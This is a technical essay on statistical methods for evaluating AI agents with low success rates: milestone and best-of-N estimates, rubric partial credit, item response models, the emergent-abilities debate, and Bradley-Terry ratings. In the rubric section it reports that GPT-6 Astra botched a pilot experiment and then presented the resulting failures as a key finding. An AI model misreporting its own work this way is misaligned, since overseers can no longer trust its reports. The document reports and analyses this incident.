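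Testing steps separately saves more work as success becomes rarer. An agent with a 30% chance of passing each of five steps completes the whole task only 0.24% of the time. In 100 attempts at the whole task, it would probably never succeed, and most attempts would end before the later steps and provide no information about them. If the evaluator instead tests each step 100 times, which takes about as much work as 100 full runs, the standard error of the estimated success rate for the whole task is about 35% of the true rate. Matching that precision would take about 3,400 attempts at the whole task.

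The success rates for each step have to be multiplied within each task before averaging across tasks. If an agent has a 100% chance of passing each step in half of a set of five-step tasks and a 20% chance in the other half, its average is 60% per step. Raising that average to the fifth power gives 7.8%, but the agent completes about half the tasks.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea in their 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as an agent's ability to acquire resources on its own. They divided tasks into milestones that the agent was supposed to reach in a fixed order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, it had to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. For each milestone, a person completed the earlier ones, and the researchers measured how often the agent succeeded from there. They then multiplied the success rates.

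When an agent could not get past a milestone, they used a method called expert best-of-N. At each turn the model writes N possible continuations, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

The agent has needed more help when the expert has to go further down the list. But the factor is only 1/2 even when the expert picks the first continuation, so the estimate would be about 0.1% after ten turns even if the model's top-ranked choice were right every time.

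### Testing both methods against complete runs

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods with direct measurement on ten tasks. Each task had two to eight milestones, and many of the tasks were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5. Each agent made 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone, starting each milestone from one of its own successful attempts at the previous one. For expert best-of-N, an expert chose among 16 continuations at each turn, in three runs per task.

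The researchers first counted a complete run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under this rule, the milestone method worked well, and the directly measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on only one task. They then counted every run with the right final answer, which is what a user would care about. Under this second rule, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven.

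| Task | Correct final answers in complete runs | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a simple program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Calculate a time from a marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Solve a chain of puzzles in text files | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

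The milestone estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. One math problem had a milestone in kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. On other tasks, an agent could guess an intermediate result or skip it. The multiplication counts only runs that reach every milestone, so it misses these successes.

Two of the seven misses could be luck in the 100 complete runs, since the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the interval. The misses on the puzzles and the freon task were far too large to be luck.

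Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates. The researchers had even left out runs in which the agent failed despite the expert's help, which should have raised the estimates. The problem was clearest on the doubling task, where the agent almost always succeeded but the estimate was 0.4%, the value the formula gives for eight correct first choices in a row. Højmark and colleagues argue that no way of converting the expert's choices into a probability can fix this. Adding a trivial last step to a task, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate without making the task any harder.

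The test provides less evidence about the very small chances for which Phuong and colleagues designed these methods. Only the program-modification task had a success rate below 20%, and its milestone estimate depended heavily on the starting point. Only seven of the agent's 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor, so the agent usually failed when it continued from them. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate under the strict rule was 1%, based on a single success.

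For a dangerous task, underestimating an agent's chance of success is worse than overestimating it. If a newer agent is better at finding routes the evaluator did not expect, the milestone method will also understate the gain, because it will miss more of the newer agent's successes.

### When an agent can save its progress

A later paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), shows that even accurate milestone rates are not enough to predict whether an agent that can try repeatedly will finish a task. The agent's chance of finishing also depends on whether a failure erases its progress. Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent has a 10% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, and it can make 40 attempts in total, each at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing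 is about 0.3%. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs any four successes in 40 attempts, and its chance is about 58%.

The same problem affects what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every attempt. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can then say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. That limit holds for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

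These limits depend on the agent being unable to skip a milestone or find another route, an assumption that failed in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. They also depend on the agent doing no better in real use than it does from the evaluator's prepared starting points.

### What the methods would cost on RLI

RLI projects are a poor match for milestones. A designer can make an animation or a floor plan in many different orders, and a deliverable can have all the required parts and still be unacceptable. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a renovated bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. The picture would have passed a milestone for producing a realistic picture. Expert best-of-N would also be impractical, because an expert would have to read several possible continuations at every turn of a long project.

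The remaining option, repeated attempts, could be expensive. The Center for AI Safety limits spending to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At the $50 limit, making 600 attempts at a single project could cost $30,000. Ten attempts at each of the 240 projects could cost $120,000 per agent, not much less than the $144,000 value of the professionals' work. Judges would also have to assess 2,400 deliverables.

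Even four attempts at each project would help. That would provide 960 trials per agent, about as many as it takes to tell the best launch agent's pass rate from the worst's. The trials would cost up to $48,000 per agent, plus the cost of judging. They would show whether one agent was really better at those 240 projects, but the result wouldn't apply to other projects.

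## Scoring partial progress on failed tasks

An evaluator can give credit for the parts of a task that an agent got right, instead of measuring a tiny chance of success. On RLI, a web game that works but looks amateurish gets the same score as a corrupt file. A graded score would separate them, usually with a rubric, a list of specific items that a judge checks one at a time.

### How evaluators build a graded score

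*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same freelance platform as RLI but uses simpler jobs. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each of its 322 jobs and labeled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. Freelancers then marked each deliverable as passing or failing each criterion. UpBench reports two scores. The rubric score is the share of criteria that a deliverable meets, averaged over all jobs. The completion rate is the share of jobs whose deliverable meets every critical and important criterion.

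UpBench's rubric score counts every criterion equally, but many rubrics give some items more weight:

graded score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Suppose a rubric has ten optional items and one critical item, which alone determines whether the task is completed. With equal weights, an agent that meets only the optional items fails the task but scores 91%, while an agent that meets only the critical item completes the task but scores 9%. Even if the critical item weighs as much as the ten others together, both agents score 50%.

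UpBench averages the criteria scores within each job before averaging across jobs, so every job counts equally. Pooling all the criteria would give a job with 20 criteria four times the weight of a job with five.

Some benchmarks turn the graded score back into a pass or a fail. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments, an attempt must earn 95% of the rubric to pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the leaderboard, passing 10.8% of its attempts. The pass rate depends heavily on the threshold. If a task had 20 independent items and an agent met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts and at least 19 in about 10%.

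The one item an agent misses may also be important. Surge AI describes a client who asked whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027.

### Models for ordered credit

The Rasch model covers only passes and failures. Psychologists have extended it to ordered scores, such as 0 to 3 points. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model (1969) gives each score k its own threshold b_k:

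P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b_k)))

An agent whose ability equals b_k has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The slope a measures how closely the task's score follows ability. With one threshold and a slope of 1, the model reduces to the Rasch model.

Geoff Masters's partial credit model (1982) applies to tasks scored in steps. For example, a student solving √(7.5/0.3 − 16) could get one point for the division, one for the subtraction and one for the square root. The model compares neighboring scores. If an agent scores either k − 1 or k, the log-odds that it scores k equal its ability minus the difficulty of the kth step.

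In Masters's model, two agents with the same total points on the same tasks get the same estimated ability, wherever their points came from. This supports ranking agents by their total rubric points, but it assumes that every point depends on the same ability. If some agents are good at formatting and others at judgment, agents with equal totals can have very different chances of completing the task.

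### When extra scores add information near the floor

When an agent passes a task 2.5% of the time, a pass/fail result provides only 0.024 units of information about its ability. Suppose judges add a middle score for a usable draft, and the agent earns at least that score half the time. In Samejima's graded response model with a slope of 1, the information rises to 0.256, more than ten times as much.

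Almost all of this comes from the easier threshold. If judges recorded only whether the draft was usable and ignored passes, they would still get 0.25. The extra score in effect replaces a hard test with an easier one. It helps an evaluator track progress toward passing only if the ability that produces usable drafts also produces finished work.

A middle score that nearly every attempt reaches adds much less. If the agent produced a usable draft 99% of the time, the information would be only 0.034. A score above the pass mark doesn't help either when agents rarely pass. Mazeika and colleagues explain that RLI's judges use a three-point scale, on which the top score means the agent's deliverable is better than the professional's. That score will matter when agents often pass, but it couldn't separate the agents of October 2025.

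Rubric items also add little when they depend on each other. One wrong figure in a spreadsheet can fail ten items that check totals calculated from it, and a corrupt file fails everything. If every pair of items has a correlation of ρ among attempts by the same agent, n items measure average credit only as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent items. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 items are worth about seven independent ones, and with 0.3 they are worth three.

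Some credit may have nothing to do with completing the task. GPT-5.5's convincing picture of a bathroom would have earned points on many rubrics, although the client needed a proper 3D model. If a rubric gives points for avoiding errors, a nearly empty deliverable can earn them because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong.

### From average credit to a pass rate

If a task has n required items and an agent meets each one independently with probability c, it meets all of them with probability c^n. Evaluators use the same multiplication for milestones. With 20 items, an agent that earns 65% of the credit on average would pass only 0.02% of the time.

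Real items are rarely independent. An agent may do well on every item of one task and badly on every item of another. The middle columns of the table show results for an agent whose chance of meeting an item is the same throughout a task but varies between tasks, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1). The more this chance varies, the higher the correlation between items.

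| Average credit | Independent items | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | All met or all missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% | 1.4% | 11% | 65% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9.8% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 12% | 33% | 55% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 95% |

An agent with an average credit of 65% can therefore have a pass rate of 65% or one close to zero. The pass rate can also be lower than the table shows, because some items are harder than others. If an agent always meets ten items and has a 30% chance of meeting each of the other ten, its average credit is still 65%. But if the items are independent, its pass rate is 0.0006%, compared with 0.02% when every item has a 65% chance. An agent that always meets the same 19 of the 20 items and never meets the other earns 95% of the credit but never passes.

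A graded score can detect gains that the pass rate misses. Suppose a new agent raises average credit from 65% to 80% on 240 tasks with 20 independent items each. The standard error of each average is less than one percentage point, so the gain is unmistakable. The expected number of passes rises from 0.04 to 2.8, an increase that a pass/fail test could easily miss.

### Rubric scores on real work

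In Epoch AI's Automation Reports, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items but didn't complete any task to Epoch's standard. The newer models that Hong tested in November 2026 also fell short on every task. Hong and colleagues used the rubric items Epoch would use to assess an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee would get.

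Zero passes on 11 tasks is not surprising at this level of partial credit. If each task had 20 independent required items, the expected number of passes would be 0.002. If the items had a correlation of 0.3, the expected number would be 1.2, but there would still be a 28% chance of no passes.

Hong and colleagues caution that earning 65% of the credit doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have earned it on the easier items. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment like this could meet rubric items about code and presentation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

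The choice of tasks can change the pass rate more than the average credit. If Epoch had kept the chart-making task it dropped, and Fable 5.1 had passed it with full credit, Fable's pass rate would have risen from 0% to 8% and its average credit from 65% to 68%.

UpBench's pass rates are well above zero. On their first attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. Agents then retried the jobs they had failed, with feedback from a human expert. This raised their completion rates by 11 to 14 percentage points but their average rubric scores by only 6 to 9. Many of the failed deliverables were probably close to complete, so fixing a few criteria made them pass. With 20 independent items, average credit changes more than the pass rate only while the pass rate is below about 4%.

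A perfect rubric score may not mean that a client would accept the work. The freelancers who wrote UpBench's criteria had instructions to avoid subjective words such as "professional" and to make each criterion something a judge could check in a minute or two. This makes judging more consistent, but it leaves out much of what clients care about. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture taste and polish. Because of this problem, Mazeika and colleagues had RLI's judges assess each deliverable as a whole.

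An evaluator who predicts acceptance from a rubric also needs to estimate how often clients accept deliverables that meet every item. If an agent meets all 20 items in 12% of attempts and clients would accept a quarter of those deliverables, the real pass rate is 3%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued for years about whether a jump in a pass/fail score reflects a sudden gain in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

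In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these jumps came from the choice of metric. Many of the tests gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the correct one. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is about p^5, which stays near zero while p is low and then climbs steeply as p rises. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, illustrates their argument with examples in which exact-match scores jump while token-level measures improve smoothly.

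*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark records only whether a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the quality of an agent's deliverables follows a bell curve, and the pass mark is three standard deviations above the average. If each new agent raises the average by half a standard deviation, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, then 2.3%, 6.7% and 16%. In this model, RLI's rise from 2.5% to about 16% corresponds to an improvement of about one standard deviation, which could have been gradual.

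Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose the right category.

Later work found jumps that persisted with a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of 12 benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math problems, performance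 stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

The researchers rechecked the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that a better score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a random option out of four scores 1.5 on average. One that knows just as little but gives each option 25% scores 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more broadly that researchers have to interpret a continuous metric relative to a sensible baseline for the task.

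Smooth progress on one metric may not predict progress on another. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the computing power used to train it. When they scored models by the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in one typical benchmark. That share fell to about 40% when they scored models by how the correct answer's probability compared with those of the other options. Accuracy followed computing power even less closely, and the Brier score didn't solve the problem.

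A model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% but that of a wrong answer from 0.5% to 8%, its choice changes from right to wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change too.

Research since then has supported both sides. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Sun and Wang found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. They argue that most evidence for jumps comes from a handful of well-known models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models in which benchmark scores correlated at about −0.95 with bits per character, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This is good evidence that general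 progress is predictable, but performance on a particular task can still jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained with different random seeds on addition problems. The models' results fell into separate clusters even with a continuous metric, so a pass/fail threshold can't be the only cause of the clustering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training.

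*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more practical objection that people usually care about the pass/fail result, and that researchers may not find a smooth metric that would have predicted a jump until after the jump has happened. This is a serious problem for evaluating agents. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can track the probability of the known correct answer from the start, but an animation or a floor plan has many acceptable versions. The evaluator has to choose rubric items before knowing which will predict success.

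### What a graded trend predicts about passing

Suppose 240 tasks have 20 required items each, and average credit rises by five percentage points with each new agent, from 65% to 95%. If the items are independent, the first agent would probably pass no tasks, the third about one and the last about 86. If the items have a correlation of 0.3, the first agent would already pass about 26. The pass rate would reach 10% when average credit is 89% if the items are independent, but when it is only about 64% if they are correlated.

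The average score can be the same whether items are independent or correlated, but the scores are more spread out when items are correlated. With independent items and 65% average credit, the number of items met per deliverable has a standard deviation of 2.1, so most deliverables meet between 11 and 15 of the 20 items. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 5.5, and some deliverables meet nearly every item while others meet almost none. An evaluator can measure the spread before any agent passes. Extrapolating to a perfect score is still risky, because one especially hard item can prevent passes without changing the spread much.

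Evaluators should report how often agents meet each required item, as well as average credit, because an agent's pass rate on a task can't be higher than its success rate on the hardest required item. If average credit rises from 65% to 80% but only 2% of deliverables meet the required standard of design, the pass rate is still at most 2%. The higher average is a better sign of future passes if agents are also improving on the required items they fail most often.

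## Turning pairwise comparisons into ratings

Pairwise comparisons let a judge pick the better of two attempts even when both failed. The judge also decides which parts of the task matter, whereas an evaluator writing a rubric has to decide that in advance.

### How judges compare deliverables on the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues chose projects and pairs of agents at random, but made sure to compare every pair on at least ten projects. The median was 25 projects per pair. For each comparison, a judge saw the two agents' deliverables next to the professional's, which showed what an acceptable result looked like.

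The judge answered two questions: which deliverable was closer to being acceptable to a reasonable client, and which had the higher overall quality. The judge could answer "equal" to either. The quality answer counted if both agents completed the project; otherwise, only the acceptability answer did. Scale Labs still described the same two questions on its leaderboard in July 2026.

The launch agents passed so few projects that quality could decide the comparison between any two of them on at most five projects. Their ratings therefore depend almost entirely on which of two failures judges thought was closer to acceptable.

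Two judges make each comparison, and if they disagree, a third judge is added and the majority decides. If one judge prefers the first deliverable, another prefers the second and the third sees no difference, the result is a tie. Each judge took an average of 17.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 11.4 for a pass/fail judgement. Comparing just two agents on all 240 projects would take about 140 hours even if the first two judges always agreed, so the researchers used a sample.

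Two judges gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance rate of 33%, which assumes judges use the three possible answers equally often. If each judge independently called a random 73% of pairs equal and picked a winner at random for the rest, they would also agree 57% of the time and contradict each other only 4% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often judges declared ties before taking these figures as evidence that they saw the same differences.

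### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a rating r and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a task. If we define each agent's strength as π = e^r, A's chance of beating B is π_A / (π_A + π_B), so an agent with twice its opponent's strength wins two comparisons out of three.

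To convert ratings to the Elo scale, an evaluator multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. With R for the converted ratings, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

The higher-rated agent wins 64% of comparisons when the gap is 100 points, 76% when it is 200, and 91% when it is 400.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who developed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a similar model in 1927. He assumed that the strength of the impression an item makes on a judge varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and that the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. The two models usually give very similar results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model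 in 1952, and Arpad Elo later popularized a closely related rating system for chess.

### Fitting the ratings

The usual way to fit the model is to choose the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The probability of all the results, called the likelihood, is a product over the pairs of agents (leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the ratings):

likelihood = product of P(A beats B)^(A's wins over B) × P(B beats A)^(B's wins over A)

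Suppose we compare each pair of three agents, A, B and C, on 25 projects. A beats B 16 times, B beats C 16 times, and A beats C 19 times. The best-fitting ratings put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. The resulting 200-point gap between A and C gives A an expected win rate of 76%, which matches its 19 wins out of 25.

These numbers fit perfectly only because they were chosen to. The model assumes additivity: the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C sum to the log-odds of A beating C. Real comparisons may not behave that way, and then no set of ratings can match every pair exactly. Hamilton and colleagues show that the best-fitting ratings still make each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which here is 35 for A, 25 for B and 15 for C.

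Zermelo also found a simple way to compute the ratings. The evaluator starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each agent's strength with

new strength = total wins / sum over opponents of [comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), each round increases the likelihood, and the strengths converge to the same solution from any starting point, as long as a finite solution exists.

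### Why a running Elo rating is different

Chess federations don't refit everyone's rating after each game. They adjust the two players' ratings by comparing the result with what the old ratings predicted:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Because ratings are updated after each game, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. With K = 32, if two agents start at 1,500 and each beats the other once, the agent that won first ends on 1,498.5 and the other on 1,501.5.

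Running ratings also never converge. With K set to 32, the gap between the ratings of two equally good agents fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 76 points, no matter how many times they are compared. A single fit to 240 comparisons estimates the gap with a standard error of 22 points, and more comparisons reduce that error.

Giving recent games more weight makes more sense for chess players, whose ability changes over the years, than for an agent that stays the same throughout a test. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses running updates to rank systems that do machine-learning research, but it processes the results in 4,000 random orders and averages the final ratings.

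Running updates are more useful when new agents keep arriving. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) uses them to decide which agents to develop further. In each round, three agents attempt 20 examples, which is too few to identify the best one reliably. An agent that is one percentage point more accurate than the other two wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. That is good enough when searching for better agents, because the search can tolerate some wrong choices, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a gain is real has less room for error.

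RLI's ratings come from a single fit to all the comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues call them Elo scores for ease of understanding, although they don't update the scores after each comparison.

### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. RLI and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, count each tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions of the model instead give ties their own probability, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

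Rao and Kupper's model (1967) assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. The chance that A wins is

π_A / (π_A + ν × π_B)

where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Davidson's model (1970) instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν × √(π_A × π_B))

In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins still depends only on their strengths, however many ties there are.

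How ties are counted can change the ratings considerably. Suppose that in 200 comparisons A wins 64, B wins 36 and judges call the other 100 equal.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each agent | 49 Elo points |
| Rao-Kupper model | 66 Elo points |
| Davidson model | 100 Elo points |

Counting ties as half a win measures A's average score, while the other two methods measure A's strength under different assumptions about how ties arise. Evaluators should therefore not compare rating gaps from benchmarks that treat ties differently. Gaps can also change on the same benchmark if judges become more willing to pick a winner. If judges also split the 100 tied pairs 64 to 36 in A's favor, A's lead under the half-win rule would rise from 49 points to 100.

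Both extensions also assume that ties are most common between agents of similar strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions this for chatbots. On three datasets, four rating systems predicted results 1–3% better in relative terms when they ignored ties. A query's difficulty and subjectivity predicted ties better than the closeness of the chatbots' ratings did. Ameli and colleagues found that models with a single tie parameter fitted Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%, and got a much better fit by letting the parameter vary between pairs.

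The same problem is likely when nearly every agent fails. If a project is far too hard for two agents, both may submit something useless, and judges will call it a tie even if one agent is much better at other projects. Such a tie reflects the difficulty of the project far more than any difference between the agents.

### Anchors

Comparisons determine only the differences between ratings. If an evaluator adds 300 points to every agent's rating, the predicted results stay the same, so the evaluator has to fix one point on the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the average rating to zero, and Chen and colleagues set it to 1,500.

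Fixing the average rating makes each system's rating depend on the other systems in the pool. Chen and colleagues tested one research system, Sequential Search, with two language models and rated it in a separate pool for each. Its rating was lower with Claude Opus 5 (1,688) than with GPT-6 Astra (1,702), even though its results with Opus 5 were better on eight of the nine objectives. This happened because its competitors also did better with Opus 5.

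Keeping a fixed reference, called an anchor, in the pool avoids this. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard computer opponent in the game StarCraft II a rating of 1,000. It also freezes the ratings of its reference agents, so a new agent's results can't change them.

RLI's anchor is the human professional, also at 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues place the agents relative to the professional by adding the pass/fail judgements to the fit as comparisons between agent and human. This gives the ratings a meaning outside the pool, but the distance to the anchor depends on very few passes. If an agent beats the professional 2.5% of the time, their direct comparisons alone imply a rating 636 points lower. The exact interval for Manus's pass rate, 0.9% to 5.4%, corresponds to a gap of about 500 to 820 points. The gap also depends on how many passes were ties with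 the professional. If all of them were, an agent with a 2.5% pass rate would be 759 points lower.

### When no finite rating exists

Comparisons also have to link all the agents, directly or through other agents. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the results don't determine how A compares with C. Even when all the agents are linked, an agent that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting rating, because raising its rating always makes the results more probable.

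The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. For every way of dividing the agents into two groups, at least one agent in each group must have beaten an agent in the other. A tie between agents in different groups also meets this requirement if it counts as half a win for each.

If no agent had ever matched the professional on RLI, the rating gap between them would have been infinite. Comparisons between agents could still have produced ratings relative to each other, but the human anchor would have been useless. A single pass by one agent is enough to make the gap finite, though not precise, as long as comparisons between the agents link them.

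One common fix, used in *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026), is to add a small, equal number of imaginary wins and losses to every pair. The size of the addition can largely determine the resulting lead. If A beats B in all 25 comparisons, adding half a win to each side puts A 683 points ahead, while adding a tenth of a win puts it 960 points ahead. A lower limit is more informative. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 25 wins out of 25 show with 95% confidence that A's chance of winning is at least 88.7%, which corresponds to a lead of at least 358 points.

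Mathieu and colleagues recommend adding new reference agents when an agent wins or loses every game. When nearly every agent fails the task, these could be weaker agents that the current ones sometimes lose to, or people with less experience than the professionals. Agents would be more likely to match a beginner's work than a professional's, so the gap between their ratings and the beginner's would be easier to measure.

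### Error bars for ratings

With 25 comparisons between two equally good agents, A and B, the standard error of the gap between them is 69 Elo points. With ten comparisons it is 110. Fitting all the agents together reduces this error, because A's and B's results against a third agent, C, also help estimate the gap between A and B. If there are seven equally good agents and each pair is compared on 25 projects, the standard error of each gap falls from 69 points to 37. This reduction depends on additivity, the assumption that the gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B.

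These figures also treat every comparison as independent, but the same deliverable can appear in several comparisons, and a corrupt file will probably lose most of them. If the outcomes of five comparisons that share a deliverable have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, they provide about as much information as 2.3 independent comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole projects, a method called the bootstrap. They draw a new set of projects at random from the original ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the results and refit the ratings. After 100 repetitions, the middle 95% of each agent's ratings forms its confidence interval. More repetitions would be better, because with 100, each end of the interval depends on only the two or three most extreme results.

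The evaluator has to resample whatever they want to generalize over. Liu and colleagues, who study how agents improve as they use more tokens, keep their 14 tasks fixed and resample the agents' runs. Their intervals show how much the ratings might change if the agents tried the same tasks again, but not if they tried other tasks. For a claim about freelance work in general, resampling RLI's projects is better. Neither method corrects a bias that all judges share, such as a preference for longer reports.

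To compare two agents, an evaluator should calculate the gap between their ratings in each repetition and report an interval for that gap. Separate intervals for each agent can mislead when the anchor is far away. If a few passes determine the distance to the professional, all the agents' ratings rise and fall together across repetitions. Their intervals can then overlap widely even when one agent is ahead of another in nearly every repetition.

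### How pass/fail results fit the same model

Pass/fail results can also serve as comparisons. An agent wins if it passes a task that the other fails, and the two tie if both pass or both fail. Hamilton and colleagues show, following the psychometrician David Andrich (1978), that the Rasch model then leads directly to the Bradley-Terry model.

Let a_A and a_B be the abilities of two agents and d the difficulty of a task. In the Rasch model, A's odds of passing are e^(a_A − d) and B's are e^(a_B − d). If the two attempts are independent, the chance that A passes and B fails is P_A × (1 − P_B), and the chance of the opposite result is P_B × (1 − P_A). Dividing one by the other gives

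P_A × (1 − P_B) / [P_B × (1 − P_A)] = e^(a_A − d) / e^(a_B − d) = e^(a_A − a_B)

When exactly one of two agents passes a task, the task's difficulty cancels out, and the odds that agent A is the one that passed depend only on the difference in the agents' ability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) applies the same result to pairs of questions to estimate their difficulty.

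Near the floor, it is rare for exactly one of two agents to pass. Suppose A has a 2.5% chance of passing each of 240 tasks and B has a 1% chance. The expected number of tasks that exactly one of them passes is

240 × (0.025 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.975) ≈ 8.3

Agent A would win about six of the roughly 240 tasks and agent B about two. The other 232 or so would be ties, nearly all because both agents failed. A's true lead is 162 Elo points, but the standard error from eight decisive tasks is about 134. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pass/fail results doesn't help, because it uses the same eight tasks as McNemar's test. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that when a large share of comparisons were ties, Bradley-Terry rankings needed many observations to become stable and often couldn't tell models apart.

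### What judging the failures adds

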